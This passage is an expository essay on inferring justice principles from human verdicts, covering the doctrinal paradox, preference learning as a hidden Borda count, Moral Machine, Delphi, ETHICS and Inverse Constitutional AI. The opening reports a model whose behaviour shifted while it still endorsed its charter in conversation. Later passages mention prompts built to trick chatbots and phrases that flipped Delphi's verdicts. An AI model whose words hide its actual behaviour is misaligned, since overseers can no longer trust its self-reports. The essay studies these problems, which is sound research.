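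The experiment used an invented, fairly simple world, and the researchers ran most versions only once. But the results show that a few cases where the rules differ can outweigh thousands where they agree. In conversation, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as much as before the change, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed its new behaviour.

### Choosing cases that separate the rules

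The obvious remedy is to ask people about cases like the third. If a learner knows that a judge follows some mixture of P and N, one such verdict is enough to determine *w*. A judge who gives Asha 5 jars must have a *w* of ¾, since 8 − 4 × ¾ = 5. Researchers can produce such cases in bulk. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 queries that force a trade-off between principles in the written guidelines for AI systems. They found that models from four companies set different priorities.

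This is probably the best use of a limited number of questions, but it can separate only rules that somebody has thought of. A collector who compares P with N will not notice a third rule that matches P on every case so far but differs from it when one partner is ill. The judges may also disagree. If Ruth says 4 jars and Omar says 8, their answers show which rule each of them follows, but not which rule the learner should apply to Asha. The experiment with the trading clerks also suggests a practical danger. If a small share of separating cases can switch a model from one rule to another, the people who judge those cases may have far more influence than everybody else.

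### Declining to answer

A learner can instead keep every rule that fits the verdicts and answer only when all those rules give the same answer. If the correct rule is among them, the learner will never give a wrong answer. One reader of Alexander's essay responds similarly to extreme thought experiments, replying "mu" (roughly, that the question has no good answer) and preferring to keep the world in a state where such choices don't arise.

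However, the learner may hardly ever answer. Suppose Asha's share of the work is equally likely to be anything from none to all of it, and the gap between Ben's jars and hers is independent of that share and equally likely to be anything from −12 to 12. Then P and N are within one jar of each other in only 1 − (11/12)², or about 16%, of cases. A learner that allows a difference of one jar would send the other 84% back to people, and with more rules in its set it would send back even more. Like Sen's incomplete ranking, it could still rule out some answers, such as giving Asha 2 jars in the third case.

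Another reader suggests a cautious compromise, choosing the option whose lowest score under any of the rival standards is highest. In the third case, this gives 6 jars each if every jar of difference from a rule's answer lowers the score under that rule by the same amount. The compromise limits how far the result can be from either rule's answer, but here the result is also the average, which neither rule gives. It can be a reasonable way to avoid disaster, but it doesn't show that an equal split is just.

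Declining isn't neutral either. Until somebody decides, the honey stays with whoever has it.

### Asking again

When a learner returns a case to people, they can judge it again and give their reasons, which sometimes settle more than further verdicts would. If a judge explains the second division by saying that Asha did most of the work, the learner has some evidence for P without needing the third case. But stated reasons are not always reliable, as Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson found when they asked people about punishment.

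The answers people are allowed to give also limit what the learner can find out. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual practice of making people choose between two options even when they find them incomparable. Someone who can't weigh Ben's extra work against Asha's empty shelf will then be recorded as supporting whichever rule she happened to pick. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies a question with four possible answers, including that the options are incomparable. This helps a learner to recover several objectives at once, but the guarantees weaken as the number of objectives grows and become empty above three, which is already the number in Sen's flute case.

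Sometimes a little more information is enough to resolve the ambiguity. Comparisons between pairs of options aren't enough to determine both how good people think an option is on average and how much their opinions of it vary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, under its statistical model, a learner can recover both if it also knows how likely people are to rate each option above each of two fixed standards. In the honey example, that could help the learner distinguish a division that everybody finds barely acceptable from one that half the village admires and the other half resents.

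Asking people about a new case helps most when they hadn't considered it before and turn out to agree. If they have no settled view, the order and wording of the questions may influence their answers, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman found even with professional philosophers. And if some firmly say 4 jars and others firmly say 8, asking more people will measure the disagreement more precisely but won't settle how many jars Asha should get.

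## Combining verdicts that rest on different grounds

Villagers who can't agree about the honey could vote on either the verdict or the grounds for it, and the two votes may give opposite results. Suppose a town owes aid to anyone who is needy or deserving, and three judges consider a claimant.

| | Is he needy? | Is he deserving? | Should he get aid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
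| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 3 | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Even when every judge applies the town's rule correctly, the result can depend on what they vote on. If they vote on the verdict, the claimant gets aid by two votes to one. If they vote on each ground and then apply the rule, he gets nothing, because two judges think he isn't needy and two think he isn't deserving.

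### The doctrinal paradox

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this conflict in courts. One of their examples, retold in Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), concerns a defendant who is liable only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. A majority accepts each ground, but only one judge holds the defendant liable. Legal scholars call this the *doctrinal paradox*. The aid case is the same paradox, except that either ground is enough to support the verdict.

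A vote on one isolated question causes no such trouble. List and Pettit's companion paper, also called *Aggregating sets of judgments*, cites Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority voting is the only procedure for choosing between two options that meets a set of attractive conditions, such as giving every vote equal weight. The difficulty arises when the answers to several questions have to be consistent. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence and in September against cutting anything else, and courts can create inconsistent sets of precedents in a similar way.

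List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. They considered any procedure that turns the judges' answers into a set of answers for the group, and required it to meet three conditions.

- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of views, provided each judge's own views are rational.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which judge holds which view.
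- *Systematicity*: the group's answer on a claim depends only on the judges' answers on that claim, and depends on them in the same way for every claim.

They also want the group's answers to be complete (the group accepts each claim or its denial), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts). If the questions include two separate claims and a compound of the two, no procedure can meet all of these conditions.

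The aid case shows why when there are three judges. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of judges who support an answer can matter. Each question in the table splits the judges two to one, so the procedure must always choose the majority answer or always choose the minority answer. Either choice makes the group contradict the town's rule. The majority answers are that the claimant is neither needy nor deserving but should get aid, and the minority answers are that he is both needy and deserving but should get nothing.

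A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. It might let a chairman decide, which abandons anonymity. It might vote only on the grounds and derive the verdict from the results, which abandons systematicity. Or it might hope that its members' views fall into a pattern that makes majority voting consistent. This happens if an odd number of judges can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. Majority voting then gives the same answers as the judge in the middle, who is consistent. The three aid judges cannot be lined up this way.

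### What verdicts leave out

A collector who records only verdicts avoids the contradiction, because the group then has no view about the grounds. But the collector loses information that matters when the facts change. Suppose another panel also awards aid by two votes to one, but both judges in its majority think the claimant needy and undeserving. If a bank statement then convinces everybody that the claimant isn't needy, the first panel refuses aid by two votes to one, and the second refuses it unanimously. If everybody instead learns that the claimant has done nothing to deserve help, the first panel refuses aid and the second still grants it. A learner with only the original verdicts could not predict any of these outcomes.

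Worse, voting on grounds can overturn a unanimous verdict. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all of them oppose the sacrifice, but each condition still gets two votes out of three. If they voted on the conditions, they would have to make the sacrifice anyway. Something similar could happen with aid if an earlier promise were a third possible ground. If each of three judges accepted a different ground, all of them would award aid, but every ground would lose by two votes to one. Their agreement would be incompletely theorized, like Ruth and Omar's on the first Saturday, and voting on grounds would deny the aid.

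It seems best to use the judges' verdicts to decide the case they have judged, and to use their grounds only to predict what they would say if the case were different.

List and Pettit assume that the judges, unlike Ruth and Omar, all accept the same rule connecting grounds to verdicts. But the table can also describe disagreement about principles. Suppose all the judges know that the claimant is poor and has worked hard, and the first column records whether each judge thinks need entitles people to aid, while the second records whether each thinks desert does. The judges now agree about the facts but disagree about justice, and the votes conflict exactly as before.

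### Preference learning as a hidden election

Chatbot developers usually collect neither verdicts nor grounds in this form. They show people two responses at a time and ask which is better, then train a model to give each response a score *u*. In the standard model, the probability that someone prefers *a* to *b* is

*e*^*u*(*a*) / (*e*^*u*(*a*) + *e*^*u*(*b*)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that scores one point more than the other wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The chatbot then learns to produce high-scoring responses, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

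This model treats disagreement as random variation around a single score for each response. But people may disagree because they apply different standards. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the learner's data, such as who the judge is and what standard the judge has in mind. They prove that when there is hidden context, the learned scores rank the options as a voting rule called the *Borda count* would, assuming unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

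In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Suppose 60 people rank the options A, B, C, and another 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Option | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins, although most people put A first. A voter gives an option one point for each option they rank below it, so the Borda count adds up wins in pairwise comparisons. Training a preference model adjusts the scores until the model predicts the right total number of wins for each option, so an option with more wins gets a higher score. Fitted to these 100 people, the standard model predicts that B will beat A in about 58% of comparisons, but B beats A in 40%.

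Voting theorists call A a Condorcet winner because it beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such winners among the known defects that preference learning inherits from the Borda count. It argues more broadly that every method of training on preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not the developers chose one. It also reports Dai and Fleisig's 2024 point that the comparison with voting is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates while a chatbot can produce an enormous range of responses, and that range changes during training.

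B's victory isn't obviously unjust. Everybody ranks B first or second, while 40 people rank A last, so if these were three ways to divide an inheritance, B might be a reasonable compromise. The result's dependence on C, which is nobody's first choice, is harder to defend. If the developers had left C out, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. People can also gain by lying. If the 60 pretended to prefer C to B, A would win with 120 points to C's 100 and B's 80.

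Comparisons also omit how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from rich families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students, but a minority badly need to know about it. Training on everyone's choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly benefits the majority and seriously harms the minority. The researchers prove that no deterministic method that uses only comparisons can always identify the options with the highest average value, even with unlimited data. This matters for justice because people in need are often a minority with a great deal at stake. But the researchers acknowledge that a method that gave more weight to strong preferences could let fanatics control the outcome.

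### An election with a million voters

The Moral Machine website asked visitors what a driverless car should do if its brakes failed and somebody was bound to die. Each session showed 13 accidents, each with two possible outcomes, and visitors clicked on the one they preferred. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The accidents varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age and whether they were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors' age, gender, income, education, politics and religion had some effect on how strong their preferences were but never reversed one. Countries fell into three broad clusters with substantially different priorities.

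A German ethics commission had already proposed rules for such cars in 2017. Visitors agreed with its rule that human life comes before animal life, but their preference for saving the young clashed with its ban on distinguishing between people by age. Awad and colleagues conclude only that governments should be ready to explain themselves if they don't follow the public here. The clicks are little help with such an explanation, because they don't record visitors' reasons. Someone who saves a girl instead of an old man may be thinking of the years she has left, or may believe that adults should protect children.

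Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 of the website's voters to build a system that could make these choices itself. They argued that nobody needs to settle the true principles of ethics first, because a machine can combine people's opinions. For each voter, they fitted a model that weights 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of pregnant women it would save, and adds up the weighted features to score the outcome.

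An election among these models could decide each new case, but a car with failed brakes has only a fraction of a second to choose. The researchers therefore averaged the voters' weights in advance, and the car picks the outcome that scores highest under the average weights. On 3,000 test cases, this choice matched the winner of a simulated Borda election among the voters' models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

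These figures show that the average is a good substitute for the election, but not that the models predict how real people would vote. Each voter had made only about 14 comparisons, and the researchers accept that this may be too few for accurate individual models. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters and simpler cases, the method found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. Several of the researchers later worked with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Many of the voters there answered as many as 100 questions, and the models predicted roughly 90% of their choices correctly.

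Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, once they have averaged the weights, nearly all common voting rules give the same winner. Designers would then not have to choose between the Borda count and its rivals, but the result depends on treating disagreement as random variation around one set of scores. The 100 people who ranked A, B and C don't fit that assumption. All of them prefer B to C and most prefer A to B, so on such a model almost all of them should prefer A to C, but only 60 do. Where voters hold rival principles, the choice of voting rule can still determine the outcome.

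Critics object to the whole approach. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that anyone who grades a car's decisions against the Moral Machine data is using survey answers as a proxy for moral facts. *Machine Ethics* argues that ethics begins with critical thinking and is not a matter of copying the majority, and that parents would be indignant if schools taught children to copy it. In partial answer, Noothigattu and colleagues would use the vote only when every technical and legal way of settling the matter had failed, and they hope designers will add ethical principles over time. That narrows the system's role, but the majority could still be wrong about the remaining cases.

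There are also doubts about the questions themselves. Noothigattu and colleagues wonder whether a car should consider gender or profession at all. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* quotes the original researchers' admission that their scenarios treated every character and every death as certain, which no real car could do. According to *Goodness behind a wheel*, some writers would combine the public's intuitions with expert judgement.

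### Letting the principles vote

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, used the same data to simulate something closer to a vote on the grounds for people's verdicts. For each of the 51,122 people who had answered all 13 dilemmas, they calculated how often the person's choices clearly fitted each of six principles. Three principles were utilitarian, such as saving the most human lives, and three concerned duties or rights, such as protecting pedestrians who cross legally. The researchers then imagined a parliament of 100 delegates, gave each principle seats in proportion to its average score, and had the parliament vote on the dilemmas.

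The weakness of this method is that nobody had told the researchers the grounds for their choices. If someone saves two children who are crossing legally and lets one elderly passenger die, the choice fits all six principles, so it doesn't show which one the person applied.

Kuilman and colleagues found that Borda voting seemed to work well on average, but that the outcome depended heavily on how they formulated the principles. To see how this can happen, suppose four principles have equal scores and so get 25 delegates each. If somebody splits one of them into two versions that fit exactly the same choices, there are five principles with 20 delegates each. The view behind the two versions then has 40 delegates instead of 25, even though nobody has changed their mind about any case.

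### Keeping disagreement visible

Other methods try to preserve disagreement instead of averaging it away. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores. The range is narrow if everyone finds the response mediocre and wide if some people love it and others hate it.

One study tested a preference-learning model on data from Anthropic in which half the comparisons recorded which response was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. The data given to the model did not indicate which standard applied to each comparison. When one version of the model was trained on each half separately, the responses explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. The figure fell to 53% for the combined data, so the model had detected the conflict between the two standards without labels.

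The researchers then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A standard model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for about 25% of these prompts. The better of the researchers' two models ranked the harmful answer higher for 13% when they judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. Its accuracy in recognising helpful answers to ordinary questions was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

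A wide range is a useful warning, but it doesn't show who disagrees or why. The method also treats the scores of two responses as independent, so it can't represent that the same people favour one and oppose the other. The 2026 method of Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues keeps more of that structure by using separate weights for each group of judges.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, model every judge separately. Their data contained 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model predicts how any of these people would rate a new comment. The user specifies the makeup of a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men, and the program draws matching people from the pool, predicts their ratings and combines them. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup to estimate how often they would reach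 a different result.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same answer. The improvement was largest for Black raters, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that knew only which groups people belonged to was off by 0.81, so much of the gain came from treating them as individuals. Eighteen online moderators designed juries that included far more people from minorities than the original data did, and this changed 14% of the classifications.

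Whether a comment is toxic is not a question of justice, and the jurors are predictions of real people's judgements that those people never get to correct. The jurors also still vote on verdicts. Gordon and colleagues' data recorded each person's race, gender and politics, but a town that wanted to balance need against desert would have to know which of its judges cared about need and which cared about desert. It would then have to decide how many seats each side should get, and that choice could settle many cases in advance.

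People can at least see that choice and argue about it, which is hard to do with a Borda count hidden in a training procedure. Gordon and colleagues' program can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. A claimant the town refused could learn that he would have got the money if two of the twelve seats had gone to people who care more about need.

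## Training models on verdicts and extracting principles from them

Gordon and colleagues' program models every judge separately, but most researchers who train systems on moral verdicts combine the judges' verdicts. Some train a network to reproduce the verdicts, which leaves the rule it learns implicit in its weights. Others search for a written principle that would produce the same verdicts, which anyone can read and dispute. Omar, who endorsed 200 pounds for Mina on the first Saturday, might never find out that a network had learned to divide by hours. He could read a written principle, but he might reject it.

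### Delphi

Delphi is a neural network that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions of everyday conduct. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI put it online in 2021 and published a journal version of the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues give an ethical reason for training it on examples in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They argue that society has not agreed on general moral principles, so scientists who programmed some in would be imposing their own. They based their approach on Rawls's 1951 procedure for finding patterns in many people's verdicts.

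The Commonsense Norm Bank combines about 1.7 million entries from existing datasets. The judgements came from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online.

| Part of the Norm Bank | Entries | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 971,620 | Actions drawn from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Actions by characters in very short stories |
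| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | Examples of racism, sexism and other prejudice |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | Short everyday scenarios with clear verdicts |
| Yes-or-no questions | 477,514 | Moral statements to accept or reject |
| Comparisons | 28,296 | Pairs of actions, one more acceptable than the other |

Much of Delphi's training data consists of rules rather than judgements about particular cases. For Social Chemistry, crowdworkers read about 104,000 situations and wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run the blender at five in the morning. The 971,620 entries taken from Social Chemistry must therefore include many of these rules several times in different forms. A rule about blenders is already a low-level principle in Sunstein's sense. Jiang and colleagues contrast their method with programming rules into a machine, but Delphi learned from many small rules that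 other people had written.

The researchers built Delphi by training an 11-billion-parameter language model, already specialised in common-sense questions, on 1,388,260 of the entries. On entries it had not seen, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgement 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, then a leading general-purpose model, did so 60.2% of the time.

Delphi's verdicts change with the details in ways no short rule would predict. It classified ignoring a friend's phone call as okay during working hours and rude outside them. For a boss's call, the verdicts were reversed. It classified riding on someone's coattails as okay "while you learn the ropes" and wrong "while you take the credit". Dancy would see the phone calls as an example of holism.

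Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi is also inconsistent and biased. The public sent it more than four million queries, and users of the early version soon found that adding a pleasant phrase could reverse a verdict. In one widely shared example, Delphi returned a favourable verdict on genocide "if it makes everybody happy". Testing on unseen entries had produced a high score without exposing this flaw, because crowdworkers rarely write rules of thumb about such cases.

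Omar would have trouble objecting to Delphi's principle, because nobody can read it. If Delphi awarded Mina 100 pounds on the second Saturday, he could not tell whether the network had learned to divide by hours or the wording had led to an error, as it did in the genocide case. He could object to the verdict only after Delphi had given it.

### Whether Delphi describes or judges

Zeerak Talat and colleagues published a critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), the month after Delphi's release. They argue that even a diverse and representative Norm Bank would be useful only for descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe. Someone describing people's beliefs expects conflicting judgements and can report them all, but Delphi gives a single answer to a new question, which its users receive as a judgement on what they propose to do. One of its answers amounted to medical advice. The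 critics also point out that Delphi's creators named "judge" as the last stage of a machine ethics system.

In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues maintain that they want only to describe moral common sense. They do not endorse particular judgements in the Norm Bank, and they say that conclusions about how people ought to act would need further arguments. They also accept that a system trained only on crowdworkers' verdicts will pick up the prejudices crowdworkers share. They think principles of justice should eventually constrain such a system from above, as in Rawls's reflective equilibrium.

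This defends the researchers' intentions better than it defends Delphi's output. A purely descriptive system could have reported that, say, seven in ten crowdworkers found an act rude. The researchers also went beyond description by including the Social Bias Inference Corpus to reduce racism and sexism in Delphi's verdicts. That was sensible, but it meant they used a principle of equality to choose the cases before any learning took place.

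*Justice After Identity* (2026) explains why designers can't easily avoid such choices. Popularity doesn't make a discriminatory policy just, yet people can accuse a model that resists common prejudices of failing to represent human values. The paper adds that a single moderate answer can hide several clusters of judgements based on incompatible values, as splitting the second Saturday's money equally would.

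### The justice items in ETHICS

Jiang and colleagues used only the "commonsense morality" part of ETHICS, so they left out the items written specifically about justice. Crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote about 27,000 of these justice items, in two formats (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*).

The *impartiality* items are about when it is reasonable to treat someone differently from usual. A writer describes how one person normally treats another, then gives two reasonable and two unreasonable explanations for a change. For example, if someone usually drives her neighbour to work but didn't today, "because my neighbour was on holiday" would be a reasonable explanation and "because she bought a green coat" would be an unreasonable one. The *desert* items are claims that somebody deserves or is entitled to something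 for a stated reason. The writer again produces two reasonable and two unreasonable claims, which differ only slightly in wording so that a model can't succeed just by noticing the topic.

Five other crowdworkers then labelled each item, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. This kind of filter hid the difference between the two rules for dividing honey.

A label of "reasonable" means only that an impartial observer could see why an ordinary person would make the claim in typical circumstances. Ruth might say that Paul deserves most of the money from the second Saturday because he worked twice as long, while Omar might say that Mina deserves most of it because she has a daughter to support. An impartial observer could understand both claims, so both could be labelled reasonable even though Paul and Mina can't both get most of the money. A model could therefore classify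 every desert item correctly without having learned how to divide anything. This protects Omar from having Ruth's principle imposed on him, but only because the test doesn't cover how to divide the money, which is what they disagree about.

The scores from 2020 look low partly because a model gets credit only if it labels all the related items in a group correctly. Guessing succeeds about 6.3% of the time, as expected for groups of four. The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, scored 59.9%, which would correspond to labelling about 88% of single items correctly if its errors on the four items were independent. GPT-3, given 32 examples but no further training, scored 15.2%. On a harder test set of items that were difficult for two smaller models, the best score was 38.2%.

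Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether models could detect moral disagreement. They collected about a thousand Reddit disputes on which voters had split roughly evenly, and compared the models' confidence on these with their confidence on clear cases. Given one dispute of each kind, the best model was less confident about the contentious one 69% of the time, compared with 58% and 56% for two other models and 50% for guessing. These disputes were not specifically about justice, but the result is evidence against the idea that a learner trained on agreed cases will identify disputed ones and hand them back to people.

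All these models are obsolete, and their scores are no guide to what current ones can do, but researchers still use the items. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) adds an emotion to the start of desert claims from the harder set, as in "Feeling angry, I deserve...", to see whether the model's verdict changes. More capable models can still disagree with people, as they did about the truck seller in Machidon and colleagues' study, although one item isn't enough to tell how common such differences are.

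### Four cases and a principle

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have spent two decades working on systems whose principles people can read. MedEthEx (2006) dealt with medical dilemmas, and GenEth (2012–14) extended the approach to other fields. Their website, Machine Ethics, describes four steps. They begin with cases where there is general agreement about which action is ethically preferable. From these they identify the features that matter and a duty corresponding to each. A program then finds a principle that balances the duties when they conflict. Finally, they build the principle into a machine, which uses it to choose and defend its actions.

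*An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) includes the Andersons' example of a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. If the patient refuses, the robot can accept the decision or notify a doctor. The relevant duties are to prevent harm, provide benefit and respect the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a whole number for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The program uses only the differences between the two actions' numbers.

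Suppose ethicists agree about the four cases below. The numbers show how much better notifying the doctor does than accepting the refusal.

| Case | Preventing harm | Providing benefit | Respecting autonomy | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Without the medicine, the patient will suffer some harm | 1 | 0 | −1 | Notify |
| B. The medicine would do a lot of good | 0 | 2 | −1 | Notify |
| C. The medicine would do a little good | 0 | 1 | −1 | Accept |
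| D. The medicine would do a lot of good, but the patient has thought hard and firmly refuses | 0 | 2 | −2 | Accept |

The Andersons find the principle by *inductive logic programming*, a family of methods that search for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Here the positive examples are A and B, where the robot should notify the doctor. The program starts with a rule whose thresholds are so low that every case meets them, and then raises them until C and D no longer qualify. Requiring at least 1 for preventing harm is enough to exclude both, and A still qualifies. The program sets A aside and starts again with B. Requiring at least 2 for benefit excludes C, and requiring at least −1 for autonomy excludes D. The result is to notify the doctor if

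preventing harm ≥ 1, or (providing benefit ≥ 2 and respecting autonomy ≥ −1).

Awad and colleagues give this same principle as an illustration. In ordinary language, the robot should notify the doctor if accepting the refusal would cause any harm, or if the patient would lose a substantial benefit and notifying the doctor would not violate the patient's autonomy too seriously.

Suppose that in a fifth case the patient will suffer some harm without the medicine, as in A, but has thought hard and firmly refuses, as in D. The numbers are 1, 0 and −2. The extracted principle requires the robot to notify the doctor, because its first condition does not include autonomy. An ethicist who agreed with all four verdicts might object that nobody should override a firm and considered refusal to prevent a minor harm. Adding "and respecting autonomy ≥ −1" to the first condition would fit the four cases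 equally well, but the program left it out because it raises thresholds only as far as the agreed cases require.

This ethicist is still better off than Omar would be with Delphi. She can read the principle, see that its first condition leaves out autonomy, and propose the fifth case before anybody builds the robot. If the other ethicists agree with her, they can run the program again with five cases. If they don't, they can't add the case, because the method requires agreement, and the principle will still require the robot to call the doctor.

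Besides agreeing on verdicts, the Andersons' judges must also agree on which features matter and how strongly each action satisfies or violates each duty. Ruth and Omar could not agree on this, since each thinks the other's feature is irrelevant. Suppose a programmer includes both features anyway and gives the program only the first Saturday. Giving Mina the larger share does better by 1 on both rewarding work and meeting need. Giving it to Paul does worse by 1 on both, so the program has to exclude that option. Raising either threshold would exclude it, and the published algorithm tries the duties in the order they are listed. The program will therefore learn Ruth's principle if the programmer lists work first and Omar's if need is first.

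### Extracting a policy from the public

Edmond Awad, who had led the Moral Machine study, and his colleagues propose replacing the ethicists with the public. Their paper starts from a weakness in the German ethics commission's rules for driverless cars, which are firm about matters that few people dispute but vague where values conflict. For example, an explanation of the rules concludes that software can't always save the driver, but that the driver's wellbeing "cannot be put last, either". The researchers suggest describing such conflicts in short scenarios, asking the public to choose, and extracting a principle from the answers. The principle would give policymakers a readable policy and machines a rule to follow.

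A test of the procedure used an invented policy, "Spare legal adults and most children", in sixteen Moral Machine dilemmas. When the people at risk were adults, the car spared those crossing legally, and when they were children, it spared the larger group. The program received only the resulting choices and the values for six duties, which concerned how many people, adults, children, males, females and law-abiding pedestrians the car spared. It produced a principle that fits all sixteen choices. The principle consists of rows of thresholds for the duties, and an action is preferable if its advantage over the alternative meets all the thresholds in at least one row.

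| Law-abiding | Male | Female | Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ −2 | ≥ 2 | any | ≥ 0 |
| ≥ −2 | any | ≥ −3 | ≥ 0 |
| any | any | ≥ −3 | ≥ 1 |

The invented policy did not mention sex, but every row of the extracted principle does, and this affects its verdicts in new cases. Suppose a car must hit either one man or a group of one man and two women, all adults crossing legally. Under the extracted principle, the car should spare the group. If the sexes are swapped, so that the choice is between one woman and a group of one woman and two men, the principle rates the two actions as equally good. Someone who had followed the invented policy in all sixteen dilemmas would have good reason to reject this principle as an account of what they believed.

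The sixteen dilemmas make this kind of mistake easy because each one puts two people of one sex against one person of the other, so the program could always use sex as a clue. The researchers acknowledge that the principle is "not a succinct description of the chosen policy" and call it the least specific logic that fits the choices. A reader can at least see the problem in the table, whereas finding it in a network would take a well-chosen test.

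They then turned to real answers to the same dilemmas, about 15,500 responses from roughly 1,200 visitors to the website. Most of these visitors were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and the researchers say that a nationally representative sample would be better. But people in a representative sample would still disagree, and no principle can fit two people who make opposite choices in the same dilemma. Somebody must therefore reduce the public's answers to one verdict per dilemma before the program can find a principle that fits all the verdicts. If they use the majority's verdict, the principle will rest on choices that the minority did not make.

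### Inverse Constitutional AI

The Andersons' programs need someone to list the relevant duties in advance, but a large language model can propose candidate principles in ordinary English. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reverse this process in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They start with people's choices between pairs of responses and look for a short constitution that would lead a language model to make the same choices.

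In mathematical terms, they look for a constitution *c* of at most *n* principles that maximises

agreement(human choices, choices a language model makes using *c*),

where agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. Their algorithm has five steps.

1. A language model looks at one pair at a time, together with the human choice, and suggests principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
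2. The algorithm groups similar suggestions.
3. It picks one suggestion at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each of these principles to the pairs and records which response it favours, or that it isn't relevant.
5. The algorithm discards principles that do not help to predict the human choices, or that apply to very few pairs, and keeps the best of the rest.

Language models already share many human preferences, so a model might match people's choices without using the constitution. To rule this out, the researchers reversed every choice in a dataset, so that the response most people preferred counted as the worse one. They extracted constitutions from 65 of the reversed choices and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one. In a larger test, with 324 choices for extraction and 324 for testing, the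 figures were 34% and 61%. The constitutions therefore carry information about the choices. But the procedure extracts principles from perverse choices as well as sensible ones, so a successful extraction is no evidence that the principles are good.

The researchers also wrote constitutions for two individual users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, using only nine choices from one user and twelve from the other. Each three-principle constitution helped the model predict its own user's choices but did not transfer well to the other's. There were too few choices to hold any back for testing, so we don't know whether constitutions that fitted the users' past choices would also predict new ones. Still, the result suggests that Ruth and Omar could have separate constitutions instead of a merged one, if each had judged enough different stalls. Somebody would still have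 to decide which constitution applies to Mina.

Hardly anyone would defend some of the extracted principles. One recommends the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It predicted about 57% of the choices to which it applied in the Chatbot Arena data, and about 58% in PRISM, a collection of conversations with people from many countries. Presumably nobody chose a response because it was too long. People may have chosen longer responses for the extra information, and a principle about information might have predicted their choices just as well.

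Findeis and colleagues say that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that a principle can match people's choices without having influenced them. Their software displays a warning about this with every constitution it produces. They are especially concerned about constitutions for demographic groups, because someone could pick the least flattering of several explanations and present it as what the group believes.

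With this method, a judge who rejects the extracted principle can read the constitution and ask for a change. She can't do that with an ordinary preference model, which in effect runs a hidden Borda count. But her objection doesn't affect the algorithm's score, which depends only on how well the principles predict her choices. The algorithm will keep a principle she finds insulting if it predicts her choices better than the one she holds.

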